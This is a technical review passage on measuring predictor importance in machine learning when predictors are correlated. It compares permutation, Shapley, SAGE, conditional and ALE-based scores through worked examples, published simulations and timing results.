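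Near-perfect correlation is a more practical problem. If X2 is a copy of X1, as in the earlier coin-flip example, the models f = X1, f = X2 and f = (X1 + X2)/2 make the same prediction for every real case. If X1 has a variance of 1, the ALE scores of X1 and X2 are 1 and 0 for f = X1, 0 and 1 for f = X2, and 0.25 each for the average. *DALE* (2022) uses two identical predictors to show that ALE finds the correct curve, but in that example the formula for f is known. With real data, the scores would depend on which model the learning algorithm returned, and retraining could reverse them.

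## What counts as the right answer when importance measures are compared in simulation?

To test an importance measure, researchers usually simulate data from a known formula and check whether the scores match the right answer. When predictors are correlated, that answer also depends on how importance is defined. In the running example, we know both the formula and the distribution of the predictors, yet the measures described so far give X1 scores between 0.19 and 1. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of importance before they design the test.

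### Seven properties and two rival criteria

Zhu and Apley make this decision openly. They list seven properties that they want a global, model-agnostic score to have.

| Property | Requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for absent predictors | A predictor that f does not use scores zero | Meaning |
| Comparable main and total effects | The total effect is never below the main effect, and equals it only without interactions | Meaning |
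| Additive recovery | A predictor with its own separate term f_j gets a score that depends only on f_j, such as Var[f_j(X_j)] | Meaning |
| No extrapolation | The score needs no predictions outside the data envelope | Reliability |
| Reasonable cost | The calculation is feasible for large datasets and complex models | Convenience |
| No extra models | The analyst does not have to refit or imitate f | Mostly convenience |
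| No model of the predictors | The analyst does not have to estimate their joint distribution | Convenience |

The three properties about meaning restrict what the score should be when we know f and the predictors' distribution exactly. The zero score for absent predictors is a special case of additive recovery, because the term for a predictor that f does not use is constant, so its variance is zero. Extrapolation affects whether an analyst can trust an estimate but does not change the quantity being estimated. A faster computer or a better sampler could make up for missing convenience properties. But avoiding extra models is also partly about meaning, because a refitted model may use the predictors differently from the one under study.

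Zhu and Apley acknowledge that some of the properties are debatable, and that the list assumes the analyst wants to know how the predictors affect the output of a given f. Their path ALE scores have all seven properties, so the list explains the design of the scores but does not independently test them. The list also does not determine how large the score should be when predictors interact. For f = X1·X2, the path ALE score falls as the correlation rises, but additive recovery does not determine whether it should.

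One rival criterion is that the scores should sum to the variance of f, as Shapley effects do. Another is that X_j should score zero exactly when it adds no information given the other predictors. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define X_j as adding no information when some function of the other predictors matches the best possible prediction of Y in every case that can occur.

The information criterion and additive recovery conflict only when the other predictors determine a predictor's term exactly. For example, if X2 is a copy of X1 and f = X1, the information criterion requires a score of zero for X1, while additive recovery requires the full variance of X1. Otherwise the two are compatible, because the information criterion doesn't specify how large a positive score should be. In the running example, both require a positive score for X1 and zero for X2. Shapley effects fail the information criterion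 there because they give credit to X2.

### Summing to the variance conflicts with additive recovery

Suppose f = X1 + X2, where both predictors are standard normal and their correlation is −0.9. The variance of f is

1 + 1 + 2·(−0.9) = 0.2.

The two predictors are interchangeable, so a fair division of the variance gives each 0.1. Additive recovery gives each its own variance, 1, and those scores add up to 2, ten times the variance of f. No measure can therefore meet both requirements. For two predictors with variance 1, the requirements agree only if 2·r·b1·b2 = 0, so either the predictors are uncorrelated or one coefficient is zero.

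Which score is more useful depends on whether the correlation will last. Suppose X1 is an airline's operating profit and X2 is its gain on contracts that protect it against changes in fuel prices. While the airline holds these contracts, its total profit has a variance of only 0.2, which scores of 0.1 each divide between the two predictors. If it gave up the contracts, the variance would rise to 1. Zhu and Apley prefer additive recovery because small scores would suggest that neither predictor influences the response, which would be especially misleading if someone could later control the two separately. They accept that the choice could depend on the application.

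### One formula, several sets of scores

The table gives the scores for the running example, f = X1 + 0.5·X3 with a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2. The permutation and knockoff scores are halved to put them on the same scale as the others.

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation, halved | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Marginal Shapley, mean square | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
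| Marginal SAGE | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| ALE main effect and path ALE | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Conditional permutation, halved | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Refitting importance and total index | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Knockoffs, halved | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Conditional Shapley, mean square | 0.3925 | 0.2025 | 0.25 | 0.845 |
| Shapley effects and conditional SAGE | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
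| Variance explained by the predictor alone | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 2.06 |

The measures rank the predictors differently, and none of these differences comes from estimation error. X3 ranks first under conditional permutation, refitting and knockoffs, while X1 ranks first under all the other measures. X2 ranks second under Shapley effects and when each predictor is used alone, and last under the rest.

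The five rows with scores of 1, 0 and 0.25 agree because the coefficient of X2 is zero. If it were 1, X1 and X2 would each score 1.9 under marginal SAGE and 1 under the other four measures, and only the marginal SAGE scores would still sum to the variance of f. The other four measures agree in any additive model with a known formula, so a simulation that compares marginal permutation with ALE, for example, needs interactions or a fitted model that extrapolates badly.

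### Two right answers to the ten-predictor test

In the ten-predictor test, X1, X2 and X3 all have a coefficient of 1. Hooker and Mentch judged the scores by the coefficients, so they should tie. Borgonovo and colleagues used the same formula but judged the scores by the total index. At a correlation of 0.9, twice the total index is 0.033 for X1 and X2, and 0.176 for X3.

The two answers' rankings of the ten predictors have a Spearman correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. An importance measure that matched one answer perfectly would seem to make serious errors when judged by the other.

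Borgonovo and colleagues found that their second ALE index, which is based on slopes, gave X1 and X2 the same importance as X3 even at a correlation of 0.9. This is correct if the coefficients are the right answer, but if the total index is the right answer, it overstates the importance of X1 and X2 relative to X3 by a factor of about five. The conditional and refitting methods that Hooker and Mentch recommend do well when judged by the total index, but rank X1 and X2 too low when judged by the coefficients.

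When Hooker and Mentch shuffled the predictors freely, X1 and X2 ranked above X3 in the random forest, which is wrong whether we go by the coefficients or the total index.

### The model's importance or the population's?

A simulation must also specify which function defines the right answer. Burk and colleagues distinguish a predictor's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm across many training samples, and to the best possible prediction function for the population. If a forest splits on X2 as a stand-in for X1, a positive score for X2 is correct for the forest but wrong for the formula that generated the data.

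Yasenov and Adams-Cohen separate two sources of error:

population importance − estimate = (population importance − fitted model's importance) + (fitted model's importance − estimate).

The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the error in estimating the fitted model's importance. Zhu and Apley's simulations measure only the sum of the two errors, so a poor result could come from either. They argue that a score should describe the given model f, but in their simulations they take the right answer from the formula that generated the data. This is reasonable only if f is close to that formula, so they tuned each model by repeated cross-validation.

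The benchmark that Burk and colleagues published in March 2026 checks whether their *xplainfi* software computes the same scores as four other packages, so it doesn't need a right answer. One test used 5,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was 2·X1 + X3 plus noise, and X1 had a correlation of 0.25 or 0.75 with X2, which was not in the formula. They trained four kinds of model with little tuning and repeated the test 25 times. For linear and boosted-tree models at a correlation of 0.75, the packages gave almost identical relative scores for both marginal and conditional permutation, apart from one package that used a different error measure.

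Such agreement is evidence that the packages implement the same definitions, but they could all still give misleading scores for correlated predictors. On the bicycle data, the *sage* package gave a different pattern of marginal SAGE scores from the other two packages. Without a right answer, the benchmark cannot show which pattern is more accurate.

### How the choice of target changes the winner

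The November 2026 study by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tests the same models against several right answers. Its 48 scenarios combine two sample sizes (200 and 1,000), two numbers of predictors (10 and 50), three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four types of formula. Each scenario has 50 simulated datasets. Some predictors are irrelevant and independent of the rest, while others form two kinds of correlated pair. In a redundant pair, both predictors enter the formula through their average. In a proxy pair, only one enters it, as in the running example.

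The table below gives the right answers for these pairs when the formula is linear and the correlation is 0.9. The last column shows additive recovery for comparison, though the study does not use it.

| Predictor | Used alone | Added to the rest | Shapley effect | Additive recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of a redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Predictor that has a proxy | 1 | 0.19 | 0.595 | 1 |
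| Its proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | 0 |

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen estimate the first target by training a model on the predictor alone, the second by refitting without the predictor, and the third with conditional SAGE. A fourth target indicates only whether the best prediction requires the predictor. Additive recovery is not among the targets, so the study provides no evidence about how well marginal permutation or ALE scores do what they are meant to do.

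The study compares two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted-tree programs and an elastic net. For predictors used alone in nonlinear formulas, the foundation models identified 94 and 91 per cent of the relevant predictors on average, and the boosted trees between 77 and 85 per cent. When the target was the Shapley effect, the average rank correlations with the right answer were 0.80 and 0.81 for the foundation models and between 0.79 and 0.82 for the boosted trees. The foundation models were therefore clearly better at identifying those relevant predictors, but not at ranking predictors by Shapley effect.

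Part of the foundation models' advantage may come from tuning. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the boosted trees' settings using all the predictors and reused those settings to train on a single predictor, which can cause overfitting. In the formula with only interactions, no predictor is useful alone, so every score should be zero. But the absolute values of the scores added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome for the boosted trees, compared with 0.07 and 0.32 times for the foundation models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that separate tuning could change these differences.

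### Values, ranks and lists of relevant predictors

The way a study reports scores can change its apparent result even when the target stays the same. In the benchmark by Burk and colleagues, the package with the different error measure was *vip*, which uses the root of the mean squared error. For a perfect model of 2·X1 + X3 with a noise variance of 0.04, free shuffling of X1 raises the mean squared error by 8, and shuffling X3 raises it by 2. The root mean squared error rises by

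√8.04 − √0.04 = 2.64 for X1, and √2.04 − √0.04 = 1.23 for X3.

X1 still ranks first, but the ratio of the two scores falls from 4 to 2.1. Zhu and Apley report the square roots of the scores, which also makes large scores look closer to small ones.

Ranks avoid this problem but are sensitive to ties. In the ten-predictor test, five predictors have the same coefficient. Any noise in their scores breaks the tie, so even an excellent measure gets a rank correlation of only 0.94 with the coefficients. Ranks also don't show the size of an error. In the Boston regression, ZN would have ranked first whether its score was 220 or 2,200.

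A rank correlation is undefined when all the scores are equal, which can happen when an elastic net drops every predictor. With the interaction-only formula, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen could not calculate one for refitting importance in 288 of the elastic net's 600 runs. The average for refitting importance covers only the other 312 runs, which probably makes the method look better than it was.

Some studies check only whether a measure selects the relevant predictors. Which predictors are relevant again depends on the target, because the proxy in the table above is relevant under Shapley effects but irrelevant under refitting. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also count every predictor with a positive value as relevant, however small the value, and give each measure the correct number of predictors to select, which an analyst with real data would not know.

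### Stable scores and equally accurate models

Researchers often repeat a simulation and prefer the measure whose scores vary least. Low variation is desirable only if the scores are also close to the right answer, since a measure that always gave every predictor a score of 1 would have no variation.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, February 2026) shows that stable scores can still be biased. It compares two ways of using several models trained on the same problem. An analyst can score each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and score the combined model.

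Suppose each of ten models predicts with an error that has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the predictions reduces the error variance to

0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55.

Averaging the scores does not make any of the models more accurate, so the bias from their errors remains. For refitting importance, Paillard and colleagues derive the same factor of 0.55 for the part of the score's error that is not due to a limited sample. For permutation importance, the same model predicts both the original and the shuffled cases, so much of its error cancels and combining the models first helps less.

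Paillard and colleagues compared scoring a combined model with averaging separate scores. They used neural networks and random forests on three simulated functions, each with 20 predictors, and ran 100 random seeds. Scoring the combined model gave more accurate refitting and SAGE scores but made little difference for conditional permutation. Averaging sometimes reduced the variance more, but the remaining bias made the total error larger.

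The study took each measure's own value in a sample of 100,000 cases as the right answer for that measure. It therefore shows how to estimate a given measure, not which measure to choose. The correlation was only 0.3 in the two functions with correlated predictors, so the results may not carry over to strong correlations.

Another common criterion is that equally accurate models should get similar importance scores, and Zhu and Apley count this agreement as an advantage of ALE scores. But equally accurate models can use their predictors differently, as f = X1 and f = X2 do when X1 and X2 are nearly identical. The table gives the scores for these two models at a correlation of 0.99.

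| Model | Additive recovery, X1 and X2 | Shapley effects, X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| f = X1 | 1 and 0 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| f = X2 | 0 and 1 | 0.49 and 0.51 |

Scores should differ if the aim is to describe each model, and close agreement then hides a real difference. Agreement is desirable when the aim is to describe the population, and here Shapley effects agree more closely across models than ALE scores do. Zhu and Apley left all conditional measures out of their numerical tests because they consider such measures inappropriate as importance scores. Those tests therefore cannot show whether ALE scores agree across models better than conditional scores do.

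### Do confidence intervals contain the right answer?

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the right answer in about 95 per cent of repeated samples. This share is called the interval's coverage. In September 2026, Gnasso published a method for calculating these intervals for conditional SAGE and tested it on samples of 500 cases with five predictors. When the predictors were independent, coverage was between 91 and 96 per cent.

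Another test used the function f = 2·X1 + X3, with a correlation of 0.8 between X1 and the unused X2. Gnasso calculated both conditional and marginal SAGE scores and judged each against its own right answer.

| | Conditional target | Coverage | Marginal target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2.72 | 77% | 4 | 90% |
| X2 | 1.28 | 70% | 0 | 90% |
| X3 | 1 | 92% | 1 | 95% |

The conditional estimates averaged 2.77 for X1 and 1.25 for X2, close to their targets. Their intervals covered the targets only 70 and 77 per cent of the time because they were too narrow for the variation between samples. With only 60 simulated samples, these coverage figures are uncertain by several percentage points, but both are clearly too low.

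Gnasso used a known linear function, which extrapolates perfectly. The test therefore leaves out the main weakness of marginal scores, their reliance on extrapolation, so the better coverage of the marginal intervals does not show that marginal sampling is safe.

More data did not solve the problem for the conditional intervals. When correlations reach about 0.9, Gnasso recommends scoring correlated predictors as a group or estimating the variation by resampling the data. This threshold may be too high, because in another simulation coverage for X2 was already 78 per cent at a correlation of 0.6 and 68 per cent at 0.9.

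These tests used normal predictors, which suited the method's assumption of a Gaussian copula. Gnasso also tried two predictors that were more closely related at low values than at high ones. The method still assumed a Gaussian copula, and coverage for these two predictors was 80 and 88 per cent. The form of the dependence, as well as the correlation, therefore affects how difficult a test is.

### Comparing the cost

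Comparisons of computation depend on how many random draws each method uses. For one predictor and 10,000 cases, an ALE score needs 20,000 predictions, the same as permutation importance with a single shuffle. With 50 shuffles, as in the timings by Zhu and Apley, permutation importance needs about 510,000 predictions if the software reuses those for the unshuffled data. Their method for marginal Shapley values needs 2 million with its default of 100 draws per case. Permutation importance can therefore need as many predictions as the ALE score or about 25 times as many, depending on how precise an estimate the analyst wants.

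The software also affects running times. Zhu and Apley calculated their permutation and Shapley scores with the *iml* package. Burk and colleagues timed four packages for permutation importance, using linear models so that the predictions took little time. *iml* was the second slowest, slower than *xplainfi* and *vip*. A difference in running time between ALE and permutation importance may therefore come partly from the package.

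Heavy computation can also limit what a study tests. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen calculated conditional SAGE only for datasets with 10 predictors, using 128 of the 2,000 evaluation cases. They found that foundation models and boosted trees recover Shapley effects about equally well, but this may not hold for 50 predictors, where the foundation models' advantage for predictors used alone was larger.

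## How do Shapley and permutation scores compare with accumulated-effect importance in published tests?

Zhu and Apley compared ALE importance with marginal permutation importance and marginal Shapley values in two simulations and on one real dataset, computing every score on the training data. The marginal scores were accurate for a model that extrapolated well and less accurate for models that did not. Most of the ALE scores were accurate in both cases.

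The tables in their paper give the square roots of the scores, as do the numbers below unless otherwise noted. The permutation scores still contain the usual factor of 2, so for a predictor without interactions they should be √2 (about 1.41) times the ALE scores.

### Two nearly identical predictors

In the first simulation, the outcome is X1 + X2² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each case is a random point on the line x1 = x2 between 0 and 1, with a small independent error added to each coordinate. The correlation between the predictors is 0.97. Zhu and Apley drew 200 cases, trained a neural network, computed the scores, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

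The two predictors do not interact, so each should score according to the spread of its own term. The table compares these correct values with the average scores over the 100 networks. Standard deviations are in brackets, and the last column gives the scores of X1 and X2 for the network where the two scores differed most.

| Score | Correct X1 | Average X1 | Correct X2 | Average X2 | Most unequal pair |
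|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE main effect | 0.293 | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.304 | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.202, 0.379 |
| Path ALE, connected | 0.293 | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.304 | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.202, 0.379 |
| Permutation | 0.414 | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.429 | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201, 0.930 |
| Marginal Shapley | 0.293 | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.304 | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689, 0.005 |

The average permutation scores are 14 and 19 per cent too high. We would expect extrapolation errors to raise the scores. The averages of the other scores are closer to the correct values.

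The methods differ more in the spread of their scores. Relative to the average, the standard deviations of the marginal scores are two to four times those of the ALE scores. In the worst case for Shapley values, X1 received nearly all the importance and X2 almost none, although their true effects are about equal. The analyst could not have detected this by cross-validation, because all the networks predicted about as accurately as the noise allowed.

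The ALE scores also varied, and some variation is unavoidable with so little data. If the outcome were X1 + X2 with the same noise, a linear regression fitted to 200 cases would extrapolate well, but each predictor's score would still have a standard deviation of about 0.03. This is because the sample contains little information about how to divide the effect between two nearly identical predictors. The ALE scores varied only slightly more than this, so most of their spread probably comes from the small sample. The additional spread in the marginal scores probably comes from extrapolation.

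Zhu and Apley did not test conditional scores, whose target here would have been much lower. For example, the square root of X1's total index is about 0.07.

### Four predictors and three equally accurate models

The other simulation uses 10,000 cases and the function

f = 4·X1 + 3.87·X2² + 2.97·L(X3) + 13.86·(X1 − 0.5)·(X2 − 0.5),

where L is an S-shaped curve that rises from almost 0 to almost 1. A fourth predictor, X4, has no effect. All four are uniform between 0 and 1. A Gaussian copula gives X2 and X3 a correlation of 0.9, and X1 and X3 a correlation of 0.2. The other pairs are independent, including X1 and X2, the pair that interacts.

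Zhu and Apley trained a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest on these data. In cross-validation, each model explained about 97 per cent of the variance, the most possible given the noise. They judged the scores against a rough pattern in which X1 and X2 are equal, X3 is lower and X4 is near zero. We can be more exact, because the coefficients give each of the four terms in f a variance of 4/3.

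- The ALE main-effect score leaves out the interaction, so it should be √(4/3) = 1.155 for X1, X2 and X3.
- Path ALE importance adds the full variance of the interaction to both X1 and X2, which gives each of them √(8/3) = 1.633. X3 stays at 1.155.
- Permutation importance doubles these variances, so X1 and X2 should score √(16/3) = 2.309 and X3 should score 1.633.
- Marginal Shapley values assign half of the interaction term to each of X1 and X2. Half a term has a quarter of the variance, so each should score √(4/3 + 1/3) = 1.291, and X3 should score 1.155.

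The table puts these values beside the results.

| Score | Predictor | Correct value | Network | Boosted trees | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | X1 | 2.309 | 2.306 | 2.293 | 2.292 |
| | X2 | 2.309 | 2.322 | 2.043 | 1.865 |
| | X3 | 1.633 | 1.578 | 1.767 | 2.007 |
| Marginal Shapley | X1 | 1.291 | 1.311 | 1.301 | 1.276 |
| | X2 | 1.291 | 1.336 | 1.200 | 1.049 |
| | X3 | 1.155 | 1.130 | 1.230 | 1.370 |
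| Path ALE, connected | X1 | 1.633 | 1.633 | 1.652 | 1.685 |
| | X2 | 1.633 | 1.633 | 1.564 | 1.648 |
| | X3 | 1.155 | 1.140 | 1.169 | 1.237 |
| Path ALE, quantile | X1 | 1.633 | 1.627 | 1.786 | 2.171 |
| | X2 | 1.633 | 1.627 | 1.635 | 2.143 |
| | X3 | 1.155 | 1.140 | 1.322 | 1.773 |

For the network, every score is within 4 per cent of its correct value, so an analyst could have used any of the methods.

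For the forest, the marginal permutation and Shapley scores of X2 are both 19 per cent too low. The score of X3 is 23 per cent too high under permutation and 19 per cent under Shapley values. Both methods therefore rank X3 above X2, and Shapley values also rank it above X1. The connected-path scores are too high by 1 per cent for X2 and 7 per cent for X3, and their ranking is correct.

The results for the boosted trees fall in between. Permutation importance still ranks X2 above X3, but Shapley values put X3 slightly ahead. The Shapley ranking was easier to reverse because the correct Shapley scores of X2 and X3 differ by only 12 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for permutation and path ALE.

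To check whether extrapolation caused these errors, Zhu and Apley tested the three models on new cases in which the predictors were independent. Many of these cases lay outside the data envelope. The boosted trees predicted them much less accurately than the network did, and the forest did worse still. The marginal scores lose accuracy in the same order. By contrast, the marginal scores for X1, which is nearly independent of the other predictors, are accurate for all three models.

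The quantile-path scores are the least accurate in the table for the forest. They are 31 to 54 per cent too high, and even the irrelevant X4 scores 0.213. For the same forest, X3 has a main-effect score of 1.218 and a quantile-path score of 1.773. An analyst comparing the two would conclude that X3 takes part in a strong interaction, although f contains none. The inflation comes from the forest's jagged predictions, as described earlier. The accuracy of a total-effect score therefore depends on how the method joins the changes, as well as on avoiding extrapolation.

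The main-effect scores do not have this problem. They range from 1.139 to 1.218 across the three predictors and three models, and the correct value is 1.155.

Zhu and Apley also report the forest's built-in out-of-bag permutation scores, which are 610 for X1, 58 for X2 and 72 for X3. They call these misleading because X1 gets almost all the importance. But the scores cannot be increases in squared error, because f varies by only about 14 units and even the worst possible predictions would raise the squared error by much less than 610. The *randomForest* package divides each score by its standard error by default, which would explain the scale. If so, the reported scores partly measure how precisely the forest estimates each importance, so they are poor evidence about extrapolation.

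The results of this simulation come from a single dataset, which Zhu and Apley describe as typical. They report that with 10,000 cases, the marginal scores varied about as little between datasets as the ALE scores did. The forest's errors are therefore systematic, and repeating the analysis would not reveal them. But differences of one or two per cent between methods mean little here.

### When the interacting predictors are correlated

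In the four-predictor simulation, path ALE and halved permutation importance have the same correct values because X1 and X2 are independent. The values differ if the interacting predictors are correlated. For example, suppose f = X1·X2, where X1 and X2 are standard normal with correlation r. The calculations below use the scores, not their square roots.

Replacing X1 with an independent draw X1′ changes f by (X1′ − X1)·X2. Half the permutation score is therefore

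½·E[(X1′ − X1)²·X2²] = ½·(1 + 1 + 2r²) = 1 + r².

For path ALE importance, we need the slope of f in x1, which is x2. Among cases with a given x1, this slope is normal with mean r·x1 and variance 1 − r². A quantile path follows the same quantile of this distribution everywhere. If q is that quantile of the standard normal distribution, the path has the slope r·x1 + q·√(1 − r²), and adding up the slopes gives

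r·x1²/2 + q·√(1 − r²)·x1,

apart from a constant. The variance of the first term is r²/2 and that of the second is 1 − r², which gives the score of 1 − r²/2 mentioned earlier. Connected paths lead to the same result, because the slope depends only on x2.

The marginal Shapley value of X1 is half of f's distance from its mean, so its mean square is (1 + r²)/4.

| Correlation r | Permutation, halved | Marginal Shapley, mean square | Path ALE | Total index |
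|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 0.595 | 0.19 |

At r = 0.9, half the permutation score is three times the path ALE score, even though we know f exactly and no model has to extrapolate. Permutation importance rises with r because cases with an extreme X2 usually have an extreme X1 too, so replacing X1 with a typical value changes f a lot. Path ALE importance falls as r rises because the two predictors share credit when they change together.

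If we add an independent predictor X3 with a variance of 1, so that f = X1·X2 + X3, permutation importance ranks X1 above X3 at r = 0.9, but path ALE importance reverses that order.

Tests of how well the measures recover additive effects do not show which ranking is better. A simulation with correlated, interacting predictors would need a separate correct value for each measure. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a difference in how the measures define importance for an extrapolation error.

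### A test by other researchers

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, did test a correlated interacting pair, but they compared curves instead of importance scores. Their function is

f = X1 + X2²/2 + X1·X2,

where X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. They measured the error of each ALE curve against the true ALE curve, and of each partial dependence curve against the true partial dependence curve. Neither method could therefore lose merely because it has a different definition.

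The table shows the results for well-tuned boosted trees, averaged over 30 repetitions. Each repetition used a draw of 10,000 cases, with 80 per cent for training and the rest for computing the curves. The variance of the true curve, derived from the formula, gives a sense of scale.

| Curve | Variance of the true curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, X1 | 1 | 0.180 |
| ALE, X1 | 1.41 | 0.005 |
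| Partial dependence, X2 | 0.5 | 0.123 |
| ALE, X2 | 1.81 | 0.005 |

The errors of the partial dependence curves are 18 and 25 per cent of the variance the curves are meant to describe, while those of the ALE curves are below half a per cent. Partial dependence errors fell to about 0.002 when the model was a tuned regression made up of smooth functions of single predictors and pairs of predictors. That model has the same form as f, so it can extrapolate well. Zhu and Apley's forest and network show the same contrast.

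ALE did worse than partial dependence in one setting tested by Heiß and colleagues. Of 1,250 cases, they had only 250 left for computing the curves, or two to three in each of about 100 intervals. For boosted trees that they had deliberately overfitted, the error for X2 was 0.60 with ALE and 0.39 with partial dependence. According to their theory, ALE did worse because the part of the error that comes from having few cases is proportional to 1/n for partial dependence, but roughly to the number of intervals divided by n for ALE. They found that computing the curves on the larger training set usually reduced the error and added no noticeable bias, which supports Zhu and Apley's use of training data.

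The variance of an ALE curve is the main-effect importance score, so these results bear directly on that score. They do not test the joining of individual changes into paths. As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have repeated Zhu and Apley's comparison with path ALE importance. Other researchers use the variance of ALE terms to measure importance. For example, *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) divides the variance of a model's predictions into shares for predictors and interactions, and trains a language model to explain them. It is an application of ALE importance, so it adds little evidence about its accuracy.

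### Hourly bicycle rentals

Zhu and Apley also compared the scores on 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. A neural network predicted the logarithm of the number of rentals from ten predictors and explained about 93 per cent of the variance in the number itself. Some predictors, such as month and temperature, or weekday, holiday and working day, are strongly related. The table shows the four most important predictors, with the permutation scores divided by √2 to put them on the same scale as the other scores.

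| Predictor | ALE main effect | Path ALE, connected | Permutation, divided by √2 | Marginal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.233 | 1.983 | 1.322 | 1.269 |
| Working day | 0.090 | 0.561 | 0.474 | 0.240 |
| "Feeling temperature" | 0.262 | 0.363 | 0.284 | 0.245 |
| Quarter | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.296 | 0.281 |

All the methods rank hour first by a wide margin. Path ALE and permutation importance rank working day second, while Shapley values rank it fourth. Working day has almost no main effect but interacts strongly with hour, because the rush-hour peaks in rentals disappear on days off. A mean-square Shapley score counts only a quarter of the variance of such an interaction, which can explain the lower rank without any extrapolation. If we take working day's permutation score as correct and reduce its interaction part to a quarter, we get a Shapley score of about 0.25, close to the reported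 0.240.

The path ALE score of hour is harder to explain. Squaring the scores gives a total effect of 3.93 under path ALE and 1.75 under halved permutation. The main effect is 1.52, which leaves 2.41 for hour's interactions under path ALE and 0.23 under halved permutation. Zhu and Apley do not list hour among the strongly correlated predictors, and the network is smooth, so neither extrapolation nor jagged predictions seems a likely cause of the gap.

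A probable cause is an interaction that changes direction during the day. Suppose X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and X2 is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. Let f = X2·h(X1), where h rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first half of X1's range and falls linearly back to 0 over the second. For either value of X2, f has a variance of 1/12, so half the permutation score of X1 is also 1/12, or about 0.083.

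In the first half of the range, the largest changes in f come from cases with X2 = 1. In the second half, they come from cases with X2 = −1, where f is rising back to 0. Quantile paths sort changes by size, so the top path combines the first group's rise with the second group's. It therefore rises across the whole range, although f doesn't do this for any fixed X2. Similarly, the bottom path falls across the whole range. The path ALE score is 1/3, four times too high, even though f contains no noise and the predictors are independent.

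Rentals have a similar pattern. They rise sharply before the morning rush hour and drop after it on working days, but not on days off. A quantile path can therefore combine the steep rise of a working day with the gentler changes of a day off.

Connected paths should prevent this, yet their score for hour is almost identical to the quantile-path score of 1.982. For a categorical predictor such as working day, Zhu and Apley's method sorts the categories by their average change before it splits a group. If it sorts them separately in each interval, connected paths will also switch between working days and days off. Zhu and Apley's simulations could not have revealed this problem, because the interaction between X1 and X2 in those simulations never changes direction in this way. Hour would rank first here even with a smaller score, but the inflation could change the ranking in other data.

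### How the indices of Borgonovo and colleagues performed

In Hooker and Mentch's ten-predictor test, the squared-change index of Borgonovo and colleagues was far from the total index at a correlation of 0.9. Borgonovo and colleagues attribute the gap to extrapolation, but the two indices also differ by definition, as explained earlier.

The linear model shows how much the definition matters, because it recovers the true function almost exactly and therefore extrapolates correctly. X3's squared-change index is 0.005 with ten equal-width intervals, while its total index is 0.083. The two would match only with about 2.4 intervals.

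The definition of the squared-change index is enough to explain the result. The values would be wrong even if all the predictors were independent, when there is no empty region to extrapolate into. The ranking would also be wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, X1 has a total index of 0.017 and X7 has one of 0.022, but the squared-change index gives X1 four times the score of X7 because X1's coefficient is twice as large.

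For the linear model, the squared-slope index is the ALE main-effect score divided by the variance of Y. It therefore gives X1 and X2 the same score as X3, X4 and X5, but the scores still depend slightly on the correlation. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 increases the variance of Y, which lowers every nonzero score by about 16 per cent.

### How long the calculations take

Zhu and Apley timed the methods on a laptop, using the four-predictor simulation and the bicycle data.

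| Score | Time per predictor |
|---|---|
| ALE main effect | under 1 second |
| Path ALE, quantile | under 1 second |
| Path ALE, connected | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Permutation, 50 shuffles | 10 seconds to 1 minute |
| Marginal Shapley, 100 draws per case | 12 to 40 minutes |

At 40 minutes each, Shapley scores for the ten bicycle predictors would take nearly seven hours. Connected-path scores would take half a minute.

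Much of the gap in computing time comes from using 50 shuffles. With 10,000 cases, a single shuffle averages 10,000 changes in the prediction. In the four-predictor simulation, one shuffle would give the square root of a permutation score to within about 1 per cent. Dropping the other 49 would cut the number of predictions by a factor of about 25 and reduce the time to between 0.4 and 2.4 seconds, about the same as for ALE.

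The Shapley calculation could also be much faster. It took at least 12 times as long as the permutation calculation but needed only about four times as many predictions, so the software probably spent much of the time on overhead, such as setting up a separate explanation for each case. An analyst who wants only a global score could explain a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 cases. This would cut the time to between 36 seconds and 2 minutes and add a sampling error of 2 to 3 per cent to the square root of the score, which is small compared with the forest's extrapolation errors of 19 per cent.

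SAGE and, for tree models, TreeSHAP would also save time. SAGE estimates the global scores directly, without explaining each case separately. Covert and colleagues point out that SAGE can also divide the variance of the predictions if the model's output replaces Y and the loss is squared error.

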